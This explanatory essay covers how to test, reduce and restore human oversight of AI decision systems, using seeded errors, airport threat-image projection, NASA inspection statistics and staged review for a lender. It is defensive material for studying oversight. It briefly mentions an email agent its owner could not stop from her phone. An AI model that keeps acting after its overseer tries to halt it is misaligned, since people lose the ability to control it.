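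A supplier with capable staff can set itself apart by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails. A supplier whose backup staff can't do the work would have to pay more often, so the promise would cost it more. To cover the client's loss on average, the sum must be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If the loss is $100,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the sum must be at least $200,000. If the client checks the work with a tool built on the same AI model, the tool may miss the same errors. If that lowers the chance of proof to 40%, the sum must rise to at least $250,000. The sum must also be one that the supplier can afford and a court will enforce.

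Since 2015, English courts have refused to enforce a penalty for breaking a contract only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the other side. Bauer argues that this can become circular when the interest is a working human fallback:

1. If courts enforce only the client's actual loss, no supplier can make a convincing promise.
2. Clients then stop paying for a fallback they can't verify.
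3. Courts see no market in real fallback, so they have no interest to protect and keep enforcing only the actual loss.

If courts enforce larger penalties, the cycle can reverse. In the model's version of England, the threshold is a penalty of 1.77 times the loss. Penalties settle at a high level when market participants expect courts to enforce more than this, and fall until they only compensate for the loss when participants expect less.

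Losing insurance can push a market over that line. When insurers exclude AI from their cover, as some began to do in January 2026, suppliers can credibly promise only what they own. If what they own stays below 1.77 times the loss for long enough, the high level collapses and doesn't recover when insurance returns. In one simulated shock, penalties were still at bare compensation thirty periods after cover came back. If insurance took the place of oversight, a temporary gap in cover could therefore do lasting damage.

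The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. Bauer set them from legal sources and earlier modelling, not from data on real contracts, and knows of no court that has yet accepted the upkeep of human skill as a legitimate interest. A proof checker confirmed the core logic, so that part of the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but judges may not behave as the model assumes. The damage may also be small, since Bauer calculates that it can't exceed the cost of rewriting contracts so that the payment no longer counts as a penalty. (Bauer runs a compliance firm and has written a practitioners' book based on this work.)

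The supplier in the model also makes its promise only to the client. An employer might collect a penalty when hiring software fails to find good candidates, but an applicant the software wrongly rejected has no contract with the supplier and would get nothing.

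## How to test oversight and when to reduce it

A client who pays for human backup can test whether it still works by planting errors and counting how many the staff catch. An employer can test its own overseers the same way.

Suppose a lender has loan officers review its software's decisions before any money goes out. It could test them in five steps:

1. State the harm to prevent. "Catch mistakes" is too vague to test, but "stop loans the applicant can't afford" tells the lender what to plant and what to count.
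2. Plant seeded errors among the real cases, such as an invented applicant whose one-off bonus the software has counted as monthly pay. The lender must be able to withdraw these cases before a payout.
3. Measure the catch rate and the wrongful override rate at the normal workload.
4. Rehearse stopping the software, and count the decisions that go through between the order and the halt.
5. Check that corrections last, by planting the same kind of error again a month after an officer reported it.

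The workload matters because attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which busy airport screeners began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. A test on a quiet morning would overstate how well the officers catch errors, so the lender should spread its seeded errors over whole shifts.

A test of oversight should also record what an officer does after she objects. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), an economist's policy brief on the EU's AI Act, describes an experiment that gave people a simple explanation of a biased algorithm. More of them identified the bias, but their decisions were no better on average.

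The rehearsal should take place where the overseer will be when the system is running. Summer Yue was on her phone when she needed to stop her email agent, which she could only do from her computer.

### How many seeded errors are enough

An overseer who catches all 29 seeded errors in a test has shown, at 95% confidence, that her catch rate is above 90%. If it were only 90%, she would have a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching them all. NASA lets inspectors take a test with at least 29 flawed specimens to qualify for certain inspections of metal parts for crewed spacecraft, according to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021).

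A test that allows misses, or sets a higher standard, needs more errors:

| Errors missed | Seeded errors needed to show a catch rate above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Two | 61 | 124 | 628 |

So 60 errors caught with none missed support a miss rate below about 5%.

Good overseers often fail short tests. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. If the test has 61 errors and allows two misses, her chance of passing rises to 41%. Letting people retake the short test until they pass doesn't solve this, because someone who catches only 90% of errors would have a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

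NASA tests each inspector separately. If ten loan officers shared 29 seeded errors, the result would measure the team as a whole and might hide one officer who approves everything. But testing each officer takes time, because someone who reviews 50 cases a day, 2% of them seeded, needs about six weeks to see 29 seeded errors.

The test also needs cases that the software decided correctly. As Koshti and colleagues point out, an inspector who called every part flawed would find 100% of the flaws. By the error formula given earlier, if the lender's software is wrong 2% of the time and an officer catches 90% of its errors, she reduces total errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 1.8% of its correct decisions. To show that, she would have to review about 160 correct decisions without wrongly changing any.

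### What airports have learned

Airports already plant errors in live work on a large scale. Their software adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again with the planted image removed, in case there is also a real threat.

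The planted images are meant to keep screeners alert by making threats less rare, and to give them feedback they would otherwise rarely get. It is less clear how much the images help screeners find real threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The share they detected rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of them a year. The study had no comparison group working without planted threats.

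The study gives better evidence that the scores measure a real skill. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. A screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than of the planted threats.

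About 100 planted threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, as long as the images were hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Meeting that standard took 214 threats on average. An employer shouldn't discipline an overseer for missing one planted error.

The airport's system didn't measure false alarms. Screeners reject many real bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system couldn't distinguish these rejections from mistakes. Some screeners could therefore have scored better just by rejecting more bags.

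A testing programme can also deteriorate without anyone noticing. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined passenger screening at American airports by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The TSA had switched off the planted images on some new machines for an extended period because of software problems. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results from the images. When a contractor repeated the TSA's covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. An employer should therefore have somebody outside the team run the test.

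The TSA issued new procedures for the planted images in October 2016, according to GAO. In 2019, HSToday reported that covert tests had improved but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed hadn't fully worked.

### Why seeded errors may be easier than real ones

Planted threats sometimes look unrealistic, as when a projected bomb seems to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lies at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is lined up. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners search 600 images with planted threats, mixed with images that contained no threat. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but occurred in only about one image in six. Without them, the miss rate at the airport would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

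The choice of bag mattered far more. Software that picks bags at random puts many threats into nearly empty trays, while a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered suitcase. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points.

Seeded errors in AI outputs probably have the same weakness. A tester who invents a wrong income figure may choose one that looks absurd beside the rest of the file, whereas the software's own mistakes tend to look plausible. The best errors to seed are ones the system actually made and someone later discovered. Even these leave out undiscovered errors, which may be the hardest to see. A catch rate on seeded errors is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

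### Checklists and trials

A checklist takes much less work than any of this. In the workshop paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) turn Article 14 of the AI Act into sample items. An auditor would confirm that the overseer has had adequate training, that she has been made aware of her tendency to trust AI too much, and that "there is a stop button". The auditor could confirm all three even if the overseer never caught an error.

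The paper's alternative is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override them correctly. This requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It's also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. When the test concerns fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to score overseers' decisions against. Small firms would find all this especially hard.

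Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, for example when a system has a stop button that doesn't work. Checklists are better at finding failures than at confirming that oversight works. A checklist is enough to show that a stop button is missing, but if there is one, someone should press it to check that it works.

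Walter wanted the AI Act to make tests of human oversight mandatory for every high-risk use. At their simplest, these tests would compare outcomes with and without oversight. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter asked for randomised controlled trials as part of the assessment that a system must pass. A lender could run one by randomly choosing which decisions a person reviews before they go out, then comparing the results with those of unreviewed decisions. The trial would show whether the whole process does better with the reviewer in it, which tests with seeded errors don't show.

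The Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't require such a trial. Including one in the assessment would have had a drawback, because the provider usually carries out the assessment, while the overseers work for the deployer. Results from a provider's well-rested volunteers are weak evidence of how a hospital's night shift would perform, so the deployer would need to run its own trial.

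Walter's two texts give different advice on what to do if oversight fails the test. The policy brief recommends limiting or prohibiting the oversight, while the article recommends keeping a system off the market in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. Techno-optimists will prefer the brief's advice, and defenders of oversight will prefer the article's. The choice should depend on how well the system performs without a reviewer. The lender can drop the review if the software is good enough on its own, but should withdraw the software if it was acceptable only because someone was supposed to catch its errors.

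### Signs of nominal oversight

An auditor who can't run a test may still find signs in the records that oversight exists only on paper. Each of them can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer approves nearly 100% of outputs | The system is rarely wrong. If it makes one error in 1,000, a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of approving 500 cases in a row |
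| She spends only seconds on each case | Some judgments are quick. The clinicians who read knee scans needed only seconds and still caught most of the AI's errors |
| She has no power to stop the system | A colleague has it, and she can reach that colleague in time |
| The records show no reversals | Staff fix errors by phone or send cases back, and the software doesn't log this |

Several signs together are more worrying than one, particularly if the employer rewards speed. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A manager who knows auditors look at approval rates can tell staff to reject 2% of cases, which would improve the statistics but make the decisions worse.

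A few seeded errors can be enough to expose bad oversight, though proving that oversight is good takes far more. If an overseer approves all five of five blatant seeded errors, her catch rate for such errors is below about 45%, at 95% confidence.

### What evidence would justify less oversight

Techno-optimists can fairly ask what record a system would need before its owner could stop checking it. SpaceX raised a similar question with NASA when it argued that its inspections of certain metal parts added little, because they hardly ever found a flaw, and that it should be able to drop some of them.

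In *A Methodology to Evaluate the Feasibility of Descoping Nondestructive Evaluation* (Leser, Parker and colleagues, 2025), NASA engineers developed a method for judging such requests. They tried it on SpaceX's records of 33,630 inspections of drilled bolt holes, which had found six crack-like flaws, or about 0.02%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 0.04%. NASA's notional target for a structural failure in such parts is less than one in a million. Showing that parts meet this target from inspection records alone would take about three million inspections without finding a flaw.

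The three million comes from the rule that if a system has had no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. (A system that fails at rate *p* gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.) A lender whose software makes 200 decisions a day can rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 after 15 days without a failure. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take 60 years of working days without one. Similarly, if human drivers are expected to have one fatal crash per 50 million miles, a robotaxi fleet would need to drive about 150 million miles without one to show that it does better.

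The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the reviewers catch only half of them, 3,000 decisions with no recorded failure support the conclusion that the true failure rate is below one in 500, rather than one in 1,000.

A record can mislead in other ways too. The first search of SpaceX's database gave a rejection rate above 2%, about a hundred times the final figure. The team had to remove duplicates, abandoned forms, holes that weren't part of the proposal, and rejections for harmless surface marks. The team also warns against pooling unlike parts. Suppose a lender's software errs on 0.1% of 9,000 salaried applicants and 3% of 1,000 self-employed ones. The overall error rate is only 0.39%, which hides the need to keep reviewing the self-employed applicants.

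NASA can reasonably ask for so much evidence because its inspections work. Dropping a check that catches 90% of flaws lets ten times as many through, and dropping one that catches 99% lets through a hundred times as many. Leser and colleagues say the decision should depend on the absolute risk, since ten times a tiny risk may still be tiny. Dropping a weak check should take much less evidence. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so removing reviewers like them would let through only about 16% more.

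An organisation therefore doesn't always need a near-perfect system before it cuts back on review. It can reasonably do so for a particular type of decision if it meets these conditions:

- Either a test shows that the review prevents less harm than it costs, or the upper bound on the system's failure rate is below a limit that the organisation set in advance.
- The evidence comes from the current version of the system and from cases like those it will handle next.
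- Someone will still notice failures, through audits, complaints or later outcomes.
- People can undo the worst plausible error, or a machine rule blocks it.
- The organisation can bring the review back quickly.

Rare disasters usually don't meet the statistical part of the first condition, so the organisation has to rely on blocks and limits, or keep a reviewer who has caught disasters of that kind planted as tests.

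### Reducing review in stages

A lender with 10,000 decisions a month might reduce review like this:

| Stage | What officers review | When the lender moves on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full review | Every decision, before payout | After 3,000 decisions without a serious error |
| Partial review | Decisions the software flags as doubtful, plus a random tenth of the rest, before payout | After 3,000 randomly chosen decisions without a serious error, or a little over three months |
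| Audit | Flagged decisions before payout, plus 300 random ones a month afterwards | It stays at this stage |

Sampling works because the precision of the result depends mainly on how many cases the officers check, and hardly at all on how many the software handles. The officers can also spend longer on each case than if they checked every one. The sample has to be random, not chosen by the officers.

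Serious errors should be too rare by then to give much warning, so the lender can watch minor ones instead, such as a miscalculated fee. Suppose these normally affect 1% of decisions, or about three in a monthly sample of 300. If the lender investigates whenever the sample contains seven or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in 30. If the rate triples to 3%, it will have about a four-in-five chance of noticing in the first month.

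An audit of 300 decisions has only a 3% chance of including any particular decision, and it happens after the loan has been paid out. The lender should keep requiring human approval before making its largest loans, however good the record looks.

### When to bring oversight back

The lender should decide on the triggers for restoring review before it reduces anything, while nobody has a saving to defend. Sensible triggers include:

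- a new version of the model, or new instructions or tools for it
- a new group of customers, or a change in the law
- a serious error, or a rise in minor errors or complaints
- auditors who miss too many seeded errors
- a failed rehearsal of the stop command

Under NASA's method, a record counts only while the manufacturing process stays the same. If the process changes, the record has to start again. The engineers examined five years of data but discarded the first two, partly because drawings of the parts changed more often in those years. They also warn that dropping an inspection may remove a way of noticing that the process has changed.

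Applying this literally to AI could make full review permanent, since a supplier may update its model every few weeks. Techno-optimists would be right to object. A lender can instead run the new version on 10,000 old applications and compare its decisions with the previous version's. If they differ on 100, officers can examine those and return to full review only for the types of loan where the new version does worse. The comparison can't show how the new version handles applicants unlike any in the old files, so the lender should also review a larger random sample of new decisions for the first few weeks.

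These triggers work only if there are people to do the reviews. A lender that dismissed most of its officers when the software did well can't return to 10,000 reviews a month as soon as an alarm goes off. It could slow its lending until it has trained more staff, which is safe but expensive. Otherwise it has to keep enough officers in practice and rehearse the return to full review, as it rehearses the stop.
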